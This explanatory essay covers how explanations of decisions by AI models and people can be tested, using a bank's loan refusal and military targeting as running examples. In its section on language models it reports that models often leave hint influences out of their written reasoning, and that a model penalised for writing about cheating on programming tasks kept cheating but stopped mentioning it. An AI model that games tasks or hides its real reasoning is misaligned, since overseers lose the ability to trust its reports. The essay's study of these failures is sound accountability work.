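The faithfulness of explanations also varies between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied a faithfulness test to explanations of many equally accurate models. LIME and SHAP both failed it 6% of the time on Californian house prices, but on wine quality SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A bank therefore could not assume that an explanation tool that worked on its mortgage model would also work on its card model.

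When inputs are correlated, a faithful ranking may change whenever the lender retrains its model. One of the lender's two equally accurate models relies most on the address and the other on missed payments, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated. Faithfulness matters more than stability in an inquiry into a single decision, because the investigator wants to know about the model that made that decision.

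All of this assumes that the model's owner is honest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, yet both tools produced innocuous explanations for them. A regulator who suspects discrimination therefore needs more than the explanations the bank's software produces.

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it decide well. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) points out that a tool calculates its explanation from the input and the output, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing more about the case from it. An explanation could still draw a real person's attention to something they had missed, but the paper cites an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

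### Heat maps over images

For image models, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Others refine the gradient to produce cleaner maps.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the basis for the network's decisions should change. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can succeed only by memorising the labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network that has learned to recognise the objects.

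The plain gradient and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. They had presumably seemed convincing because an object's outline looks like a sensible basis for recognising it.

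Looking at the maps could mislead in other cases too. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers. But the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were now unrelated to the original signs.

A method that fails these tests is useless for finding out what a particular network does. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can depend on the parameters without depending on them in the right way. The result also depends on how the test is set up. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) mentions that Guided Backpropagation passes a later version of the randomisation test, which uses images that combine several objects or parts of objects.

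### Saying what would have changed the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a simpler kind of explanation. For example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. A program finds such a statement by searching for a small change to the input that produces a different result. The applicant learns something she may be able to act on or dispute, and the bank need not reveal how its model works.

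This kind of explanation has an advantage over LIME and SHAP because anyone with access to the model can check it by running the changed application. If the result changes, the explanation is true of that model. It also avoids the problems that approximation and the choice of baseline cause with the other tools.

A true counterfactual can leave out what matters most. Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals can be true at once, and they suggest giving applicants a varied set instead of only the smallest change. Suppose the model would have accepted the baker if she had been trading for two years, or if she had lived in another district. The bank could tell her about the trading history and not mention the address. Its letter would be accurate, but she would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

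Which change counts as the smallest also depends on how different quantities are compared. There is no natural way to weigh £5,000 of income against six months of trading, so somebody has to choose one. Some changes are impossible, such as becoming younger, and a program that alters one input at a time can describe a person who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of trading history. Wachter and colleagues would let the choice depend on what the applicant can realistically change. That suits an applicant who wants a loan next year, but a court looking for discrimination needs to know whether the decision depended on things she cannot change.

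### Tracing the calculation inside

Researchers with access to a network's parameters can try to follow how it produced an output, though its individual units can seldom be interpreted. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a method to address this problem, called circuit tracing, and reported its findings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first train a second network to reproduce what the model's layers do, using many more units, only a few of which are active at any time. These units, called features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or numbers that end in 9, more often than the model's own units do. For a given prompt, a program calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. It discards weak connections and draws the rest as a graph. People label each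 feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Finally, the researchers change a feature inside the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph of its calculation contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This counterfactual test is much stronger evidence than the graph alone that the model used the intermediate step.

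The same model added 36 and 59 by an unusual method that combined two paths through the network. One path estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method schools teach, which is to add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1. Its training text contains many descriptions of that method, so the answer was plausible, but it was not faithful to the computation the model had performed.

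Circuit tracing covers only part of what a model does. Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and reading one could take hours even when the prompt had only a few dozen words. A loan applicant's letter and accounts would be far longer. The second network reproduces the original imperfectly, and the graph includes the difference as error that nobody can interpret. The method also does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to use.

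Shortcuts for finding the important features have had limited success. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to rank 116 internal features, then altered the features to measure how much each one mattered. The correlation between the ranking and the measured effects was between 0.26 and 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SHAP showed no significant agreement with the measured effects on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Researchers therefore still have to intervene on features to find out what they do, even when people can label them.

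### Asking the model

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought, or explain an answer afterwards. To test whether either account is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. They usually add a hint to the question and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful account should mention it.

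Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. These cues reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported answers the cues had favoured, only one mentioned the cue. The others gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong option.

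Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

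These rates are for models released in early 2025, and they apply only where a hint changed the answer. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint might still describe several real influences, so the rates do not mean that three quarters of a model's reasoning is false. The hints also made reasoning unnecessary, since a model could copy the answer. When a model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, the text has to contain some of the calculation, so it is less likely to be irrelevant to the answer.

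Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue. On some tasks the answer often changed, so the model was using what it had written. On other tasks the answer rarely changed, which suggests that the model would have reached the same answer whatever the text contained.

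Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model which cheated on programming tasks often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat. When they penalised it for this during training, it went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A bank that buys access to a language model may not know whether the developer trained it in this way, so it cannot tell from the written reasoning alone how far to trust it.

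### Investigating one decision

Suppose the baker complains that the bank's credit model refused her because of her address, and the bank has kept her application and the model parameters it used that day. An investigator can change the address and run the model again. If the refusal becomes an acceptance, the address made the difference in her case. LIME or SHAP scores may help the investigator decide which of several hundred inputs to change first, but the rerun is needed to show whether changing an input changes the decision.

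If the result stays the same, the investigator cannot yet clear the bank. Another input, such as the branch where she has her account, may have indicated her district to the model, or the address and another input may each have been enough for a refusal. The investigator would have to change several inputs together and keep the altered applications realistic.

If a language model assessed her letter, one rerun would not show whether the district mattered, because these models usually choose their output partly at random and can give different answers to the same input. The investigator would run the original letter and a version with a different district many times each and compare how often the model refuses. This shows whether the district affects the chance of refusal, though perhaps not whether it caused this particular refusal. Circuit tracing might also show how the district's name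 influenced the answer, provided that changing the relevant features changes the result. Failing to find a path from the name to the answer would prove little, because the traced graph leaves out so much of the model's calculation.

The written reasoning is also worth reading if the bank kept it. A sentence about bad debts in her district would be a strong lead, which the investigator could check with reruns. If there is no such sentence, that is weak evidence that the district played no part, because models have often left out hints that changed their answers. If the bank did not keep the text and asks the model for its reasons only after she complains, the answer will come from a new calculation, and the investigator will have to test that too.

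## How well people know the reasons for their own decisions

A bank can't rerun its loan officer as it can a credit model, so it has to decide how far to trust his explanation of why he refused the baker a loan. Psychologists have tested such explanations by arranging for something to influence a decision, then checking whether people mention it when they give their reasons. Researchers later used hints to test language models in much the same way.

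### Influences that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the best-known experiments on whether people know the reasons for their decisions. In one, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

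In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Over eight such tests, learning the relevant pair doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

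People can also get cause and effect backwards when they explain their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson showed people an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly, while his looks, mannerisms and accent stayed essentially the same. Most of those who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most of the others found them irritating. The people who saw the cold version said that the traits had made them dislike the teacher, and denied that their dislike had affected how they rated the traits.

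Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people usually explain a decision by choosing a plausible cause, not by examining the process that produced it. They judge what is plausible from common ideas about why people like a teacher or buy a product. Their explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and tend to be wrong otherwise. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, for instance, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but persistently denied that the others had influenced them. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

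On this theory, the loan officer would give much the same explanation for the refusal as a colleague who had only read the baker's file. A requirement of two years' trading comes to mind as a reason because it is sensible, but a vague association between a district and bad debts does not.

These experiments show less about any one person. About 10% of the students would have named Tide without learning the word pairs, so the pairs account for only about half of the 20% who named it after learning them. A student who said he named Tide because his mother used it may have been right, and nobody can tell which students gave the wrong reason.

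### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual errors. An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, he handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

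People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces made no difference overall.

Many people then explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, because the reason was sincere but could not have been the basis of the choice. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those for real choices and those for swapped ones.

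Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so.

The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that confidence and detail are poor evidence that a person's reason is faithful. It does not establish that ordinary explanations are also mostly confabulated, a possibility they raise because those explanations look the same as explanations of swapped choices. A person holding the wrong photograph has been misled about what she chose and has to find a reason for it, whereas a person holding the right one may simply remember her reason. Some participants with swapped photographs gave reasons that applied only to the face they had originally picked, such as praising the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked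 solemn, so at least some memory of the original choice had survived.

### Predicting what judges will do

Choices between stockings or between photographs have no consequences for the person choosing. To study decisions with serious consequences, researchers have used court records to find which facts predict the outcome.

*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of bail decisions in two courts. One followed the principles of due process, weighing and combining the relevant facts of each case. The other was a simple rule based on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and a previous bench. The simple rule predicted the judges' decisions better in both courts, and Dhami describes the judges as "passing the buck". The earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, so judges who followed them were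 not indirectly taking the facts into account.

Later evidence makes it less certain that judges think this way. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) compared the same type of simple rule, which considers one fact at a time and stops at the first that settles the matter, with models that weigh several facts together. They used 639 cases decided by two traffic judges in an Israeli town. They did not reproduce Dhami's result, although the simple rule did nearly as well as weighing while using only a fraction of the facts. They also report a criticism that Dhami's method favoured the simple rule by giving it one more adjustable number than its competitor.

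Like the lender's two equally accurate models, two judges may work differently but give nearly the same sentences. If one weighs everything and the other stops at the first decisive fact, a reader may not be able to tell from their records which judge does which.

In 2024 the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that features of defendants' faces in police photographs helped predict whether judges would jail them. A judge could hardly justify a decision by citing the defendant's face. But a photograph may also reflect other things that the judge knew or saw in court, so this result does not prove that the face itself influenced the judge.

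None of this research shows that judges are wrong about their own reasons. A magistrate who follows the prosecution may know that she does. To find out, researchers would have to compare judges' own accounts with the models. Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to do this, but both traffic judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

### Objections to the sceptical experiments

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They also say they were bad at this, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect. The share of people who were wrong in these experiments still can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong about ordinary decisions.

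Some participants may also have said what they thought the experimenter would find sensible. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants how they should respond. Someone who has just praised the quality of a pair of stockings may find it absurd to suggest that its position mattered, and deny it for that reason. Nisbett and Wilson themselves noticed that people glanced worriedly at the interviewer when asked about position.

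Another objection in the same critique concerns the use of observers. Nisbett and Wilson treat it as evidence against self-knowledge when participants and observers give the same reasons. But a woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining may know her reason directly, even if a bystander would give the same explanation. Agreement is compatible both with direct self-knowledge and with people inferring their own reasons as an observer would. A more informative test is whether people explain their own decisions more accurately than observers do.

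Another objection is that the experimenters asked about the wrong cause. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have examined the stockings from left to right and waited to choose until they had seen them all. If so, a shopper might have preferred the last pair because it seemed at least as good as the one before. Position would have affected her choice only through the order of her comparisons. She could truthfully say that she had not considered position, and might have answered accurately if asked how she compared the pairs. Ben Newell and David Shanks made this kind of criticism in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, arguing that many studies had not adequately tested people's awareness.

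This objection supports the shopper's claim to self-knowledge, but it would be less help to a bank. Suppose files from one district always reach the loan officer at the end of the day, when he is tired and refuses more people. His account of how he read each file might be accurate, but the district would still have contributed to the refusals. An applicant from that district would want to know this, even though the officer had never thought about where she lived.

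### Reporting what mattered in a hundred choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that tested self-knowledge in a way that avoids several of these problems. The studies had 1,144 participants, all in the United States. Some of them made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. For each choice, a table described both options by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

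To find out how much the attributes had really mattered, the researchers fitted models to the choices. In the fullest model, a person gives each option a value

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is the option's rating on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person puts on it. She then chooses the option with the higher value. Suppose that she puts 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 and 0.1) is worth 0.695 to her, and a smaller one with a perfect kitchen (0.4 and 1.0) is worth 0.50, so she takes the large one. One such choice reveals little, but over 100 choices the researchers can estimate how much kitchen she will give up for extra space.

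They also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide by one attribute alone, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of people used the full method. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relationship. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82, and the average for films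 was 0.52.

People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which of the shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. A person may therefore be right that size mattered most to her but wrong about whether she weighed it against other attributes.

The researchers then repeated the test with observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant made and tried to estimate that person's weights. Observers were paid for accuracy, unlike the original participants. Their average correlations were still lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is evidence against the view that people work out their own reasons just as an outsider would, at least for choices of this kind.

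The fact that people described their own decisions more accurately than observers did does not prove that they observed their own thinking. Someone might remember how she chose homes in the past, or have a theory about herself, such as that she would hate a small house. Morris and colleagues doubt that such memories and theories explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers similar in age or background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers. But they accept that their data do not rule this out. For a bank that wants to know what its loan officer relied on, the accuracy of his account matters more than its source.

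The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated the correlation, predicting 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty members, who predicted 0.32 on average, were less accurate than graduate students. The experts' average prediction for the shortcuts, however, was about right.

Averages hide large differences in how accurately people reported the reasons for their decisions, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured reliably identified the accurate people, including questionnaires about how well they thought they understood themselves. A manager therefore has no good reason to trust a loan officer's account of a decision more because the officer considers himself self-aware.

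### Choosing a school

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, used a similar method and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked people to imagine choosing a high school for their children. Each person made 14 choices, each between three invented schools that differed on seven attributes, such as the graduation rate and average test scores. Afterwards, people said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

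The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.52 in a mixed group of parents and non-parents, and 0.54 among parents of high-school-age children. Even perfect self-knowledge would not have produced a correlation of 1, because fourteen choices are too few to measure anyone's weights precisely. To allow for this, the researchers simulated people who always chose according to their stated weights. The simulated correlations were 0.79 and 0.77, well above those of the real participants.

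The researchers also calculated which school each set of weights would favour. The stated and fitted weights favoured different schools in 18% of the mixed group's choices and 16% of the parents'. A family that delegated the choice to someone who followed its stated weights would therefore usually get the school its fitted weights favoured, but about one time in six it would not.

One version of the experiment added an overall grade for each school, from A+ to F, supposedly from a ratings website. On average, people gave the grade between 12% and 17% of the weight in their choices, but said they had given it between 6% and 12%. They relied on somebody else's summary score more than they realised, or more than they would admit. The same could happen to a loan officer who sees a model's risk score next to an application, though nobody in this experiment was working with a model.

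The two research teams' results differ less than their conclusions. The correlation for schools is close to the one for films, and both could be described as moderate. Yet Morris's team describes people as often highly accurate, while Cash and Oppenheimer say that people did not know how much weight they had placed on the attributes.

Cash and Oppenheimer also calculated their correlations differently. Morris's method compares the weights one person gives to different attributes, while theirs compares the weights different people give to one attribute. Suppose almost everyone cares a great deal about graduation rates and very little about how many students take advanced courses. In Morris's method, a person gets credit for knowing that graduation rates mattered more to her. Cash and Oppenheimer's method tests whether people who say they care more about graduation rates than others do actually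 give them more weight, so knowing what everyone cares about earns no credit. This test is harder, which is probably part of why their figures were lower.

### The same test on language models

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave a version of this test to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They trained the models to have random preferences, because correct answers about ordinary ones could have come from guessing what most people like, such as high ceilings.

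The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed on five attributes. A program assigned each character a random weight for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The training examples did not include the weights.

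Once the models were trained, the researchers had them make new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices. In separate conversations, where the models could not see the choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from copies of the models without this training barely correlated with the fitted weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common-sense guesswork cannot explain the result.

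The researchers then trained the models to report weights by showing them the correct weights for half the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with new characters for whom the researchers had implanted no preferences, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what those characters would like. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

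Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with people, for whom they give a highest known correlation of about 0.80, although Morris's second study of homes had reached 0.86. The figures look similar, but they measure different things:

| Who reported the weights | Choices used to fit the weights | Attributes | What the correlation compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes | 100 per person | 9 | One person's weights with each other | 0.80 and 0.86 |
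| People choosing films | 100 per person | 9 | One person's weights with each other | 0.57 |
| People choosing schools | 14 per person | 7 | Different people's weights for one attribute | 0.52 and 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, before and after training in self-report | 50 per character | 5 | All weights for all characters together | 0.54 and 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, before and after training in self-report | 50 per character | 5 | All weights for all characters together | 0.50 and 0.75 |

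The tasks differed too. People reported on preferences they already had, and could remember some of the choices they had just made. The models had recently acquired random preferences and could not see their choices, but the researchers averaged ten reports from them, which removes some of the noise. The human participants received no examples of correct reports to learn from. The table therefore does not show that people know themselves better than these models do, or that training closed the gap.

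The experiment did not test for introspection, and the researchers do not claim that the models introspected. Training that gave a model Macbeth's preference for low ceilings may also have taught it, separately, to say that Macbeth prefers low ceilings, so that the preference played no part in the model's answer. However, the models also improved at reporting preferences that nobody had implanted, which makes it less likely that they had learned only to repeat what they had been taught.

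These results look better than those for models' written reasoning, which usually left out a hint that had changed the answer. But the hint experiments tested whether a model would mention an influence without being told to, whereas here the researchers named five attributes and asked about each. The studies of people differed in the same way. The people choosing homes rated a list of nine attributes, while those choosing stockings had to think of the right influence themselves.

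### When a person's account is likely to be accurate

People report the reasons for their choices most accurately when a table lists everything that could matter, they decide many similar cases, and someone asks them about each item soon afterwards. Some professional decisions are fairly close to this. A loan officer who reads the same form hundreds of times a year can probably say with reasonable accuracy how much weight he gives to income compared with savings. His bank can check by fitting weights to his past decisions and comparing them with the weights he states.

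This check would work less well for the factor that decided the baker's case, which was the officer's association of a district with bad debts. That association is not on the form, and the officer may not think of it as something he weighs. He also has a motive not to notice it or not to mention it. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate when social biases affect their choices, or may hide what they know. They also think it plausible that influences are harder to report when nobody has set them out in a table. An accurate report about nine listed attributes is therefore weak evidence that an unlisted tenth had no effect.

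Perceptual judgements meet these conditions less well. A detective who picks out one of several faces has no table of features, and he may find it hard to say what makes two faces look alike to him. Of these experiments, the one with swapped photographs is closest to his task, and witnesses who have identified a suspect also show choice blindness. He may be right about who is in the picture but wrong about how he recognised him. If he says he recognised the man's jaw, for example, he may have noticed it only after making up his mind.

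Speed may matter too, though the evidence is limited. People noticed more of the swapped photographs when they had unlimited time, but they still missed most of them. In the studies of homes and films, people had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. A fund manager who sells a holding in a hurry has neither advantage, but those studies did not vary the waiting time or the instruction, so they cannot show how much less she would know about her reasons.

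The stated reason for a one-off decision is hard to check because there are no similar decisions to compare it with. Morris's team found in simulations that it needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights accurately. An analyst who nominates a man for a strike may make a few dozen comparable decisions, in changing circumstances, or only one. Her account could be entirely accurate, but fitted weights could not confirm it. An inquiry would have to rely on what she wrote at the time and which records she opened before deciding.

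## Choosing targets in war

After a strike kills the wrong people, investigators try to find out why someone chose that target. The reason matters because, under the law of armed conflict, an attack's legality depends mainly on what the commander knew and believed beforehand rather than on who died.

### What the law asks of a commander

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists attackers' main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines these duties more exactly. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the basic duties as binding.

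Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. If there is doubt, the treaty requires them to treat a person as a civilian and to assume that a school is not in military use. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

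What an attacker expects and anticipates depends on what he knows before the attack. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to much of northern Norway because he thought Soviet troops were pursuing him. They were not, so the destruction was unnecessary, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded that it was necessary, given how the situation appeared to him. Later courts have required more than an honest belief. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

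A commander can kill civilians by mistake without breaking the law, and he can also break it even if he happens to hit a fighter. Suppose he bombs a house because of a rumour, and rescuers find rockets in the cellar. The rockets are a justifying reason for the attack, but he did not know about them, so they are not evidence that he had checked his target.

To apply this test, a court has to find out what information the commander had, what he concluded from it and what else he could have checked. It needs to know his grounds for believing the target was lawful, but not everything that influenced him. If those grounds were a number from a learned model, the court also has to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on that number.

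### From phone records to a name on a list

The most detailed public account of a machine-learning model that selects people as targets is *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham. It describes Lavender, a program that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023, and is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The army disputed the account and told *The Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have not inspected the program, so the details depend on the officers' testimony.

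According to the officers, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then ran it on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Lavender gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of either group. A book about such systems by an Israeli intelligence commander lists facts that could raise a score, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

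The choice of training examples affects who gets a high score. One officer said the examples of militants had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on these employees will tend to give high scores to others who communicate in similar ways. The officers said Lavender wrongly marked police and civil-defence workers, as well as militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

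According to one officer, the army lowered the score needed to become a target when it was short of targets. A man could therefore be nominated even though nothing about him had changed. No explanation of his score could reveal that the demand for more targets was part of the reason.

+972 Magazine reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The officers said the army approved Lavender for general use after staff checked a few hundred of the names and found about 90% of them correct. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly.

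An average error rate also understates the risk to people just above the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, and 50 of them are not militants. Another 1,000 score between 80 and 90, and 250 of them are not militants. With the threshold at 90, the error rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold to 80 raises the overall rate to 15%, but the rate among the people added is 25%.

Next, an officer had to approve each target. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that he was male. A woman's name indicated a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone. An officer who checks only a target's sex has little basis for disagreeing with the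 machine, whatever experiments show about deference to machine advice.

The score also does not measure proportionality, which depends on who else is in the building. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army replied that it assesses proportionality for each strike individually.

### What an investigator could reconstruct

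Israel has not published what data Lavender records. An army could keep the same records of a target nomination as a bank can keep of a credit decision. It could also record the threshold in use that day, what material the approving officer opened, and for how long.

With those records, an investigator could rerun the nomination. Suppose the man scored 83 against a threshold of 80, and his score falls to 60 when she removes the data on his second-hand phone, which once belonged to a militant. She then knows that the phone put him on the list, and can ask whether anyone knew he had bought it second-hand. The officers said that Lavender did mark people for using a militant's old phone.

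She might learn from the rerun that the officer never opened the man's file, which matters legally because checking it was a feasible precaution. She could not learn from it whether the man was a militant, or what the officer thought during those 20 seconds.

A commander can reasonably rely on a device without understanding it. A ship's captain trusts radar without knowing how it works, because others have tested it and he knows roughly when it fails. One could defend a targeting model in the same way if the army had tested it on people like those it was now scoring and commanders knew its typical mistakes. This defence would be weak for Lavender as the officers describe it, because they knew it confused certain civilians with militants, and checking the file would have caught some of those mistakes. A 90% success rate on a sample is evidence about the list as a whole, but the duty to verify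 applies to each attack.

### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

People have made similar mistakes without a machine-learning model. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airlines and the Iranian air force used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

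The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter about to attack. A sailor had picked up a military identification code that the crew associated with F-14s. Investigators later concluded that the code had probably come from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor also looked for the flight in a timetable of commercial flights but missed it. The aircraft did not reply to the warnings the ship broadcast. Crew members then reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

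The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the data on tape. The tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. It was also transmitting a civilian code. Data from another American warship, USS Sides, matched the tapes.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once crew members believed they were facing an F-14, they unconsciously distorted later information to fit. If he was right, they confabulated under pressure, and their testimony about a descent that never took place was apparently sincere.

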